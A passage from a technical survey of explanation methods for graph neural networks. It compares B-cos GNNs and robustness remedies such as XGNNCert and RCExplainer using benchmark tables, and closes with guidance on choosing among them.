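The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the input's entries, with weights that depend on the input. Stacking such layers and adding up messages preserves this form, so the final score splits exactly into one contribution for each feature of each node. A single forward and backward pass can compute these contributions.

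Groß and colleagues used the Jaccard score to compare node explanations with known answers, with each explanation marking as many nodes as the true answer contains. They built the Di-Halo-Benzene dataset, in which the label depends on which halogen atoms a ring carries and where.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients | GSAT | B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motif | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
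| Di-Halo-Benzene | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

The gains are large, and each explanation takes about a millisecond. But each column uses a different model or explainer, so the scores do not show whether B-cos models learn the intended patterns better or whether their explanations are more faithful to what the models learned. The GSAT models also fell short of their published accuracy.

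The effect on predictive performance depends on the task. With $B = 2$, F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on NCI1, a set of molecules screened against lung cancer cells, and from 0.79 to 0.73 on a set screened against HIV. F1 rose from 0.86 to 0.93 on the digits.

The decomposition is exact, but it does not predict what would happen if a node were removed. Suppose a node adds up messages $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$ from two neighbours, and $\hat{\mathbf{w}} = (1, 0)$ with $B = 2$. The sum has length 5 and a cosine of 0.6 with the weights, so the output is $5 \times 0.36 = 1.8$. The decomposition credits all of this to the neighbour that sent $(3, 0)$, yet deleting the other neighbour raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. A user who wants to know the effect of removing a node therefore still needs a deletion test.

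The method requires models that add up messages, and it assigns contributions to nodes but not edges. For nitrobenzene, it could mark the nitrogen and the oxygens but not the bonds between them. The main experiments also do not measure stability under noise or attack. Exact contributions can change sharply when the input changes, because the weights also depend on the input.

### Choosing a remedy

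The remedies promise different things, and none combines a proof of stability with good evidence of faithfulness.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it promises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Training | No guarantee for explanations | Small evidence base, with no attacks on its explanations |
| XGNNCert | Training and explainer | A rerun keeps some of the marked edges | Most votes do not depend on the graph's real edges |
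| FGAI | Training | No guarantee | Only for attention, and one term has no gradient |
| RCExplainer | Explainer | No guarantee | Its designers tested only random noise |
| RoboGExp | Explainer | The old explanation remains valid | Gap in the proof |
| V-InFoR | Explainer | No guarantee | Poor results under a two-edge attack |
| B-cos GNNs | Architecture | Contributions add up to the output | Contributions do not predict the effect of deletions |

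RCExplainer is the most practical choice when the model cannot be changed, provided the evaluator has the training graphs and access to the model's internal representations. XGNNCert accepts any explainer that scores edges, but it does not fit this case because it requires training the GNN on hybrid subgraphs as well as ordinary graphs. With 30 groups, a GNN trained only on ordinary graphs mislabelled 35% to 65% of the hybrid subgraphs.

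Of the methods covered here, only XGNNCert proves that a rerun will agree with the original explanation when a hostile user can alter the graph. It is worth using only if the voting model depends on the graph's edges. Otherwise, the evaluator can attack a simpler explainer as strongly as possible, then use deletion tests to check whether the marked edges still matter. This guarantees nothing, but it tests the model that people actually use.

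A developer who has not yet trained a model has the most options. B-cos layers are a good option when node explanations are enough and the loss of accuracy is acceptable. For a model with attention, adversarial training is a sensible baseline to compare with FGAI, since it did nearly as well on several measures. Developers can also combine methods, for example by training a B-cos GNN on attacked graphs, but they should still test how stable its explanations are.
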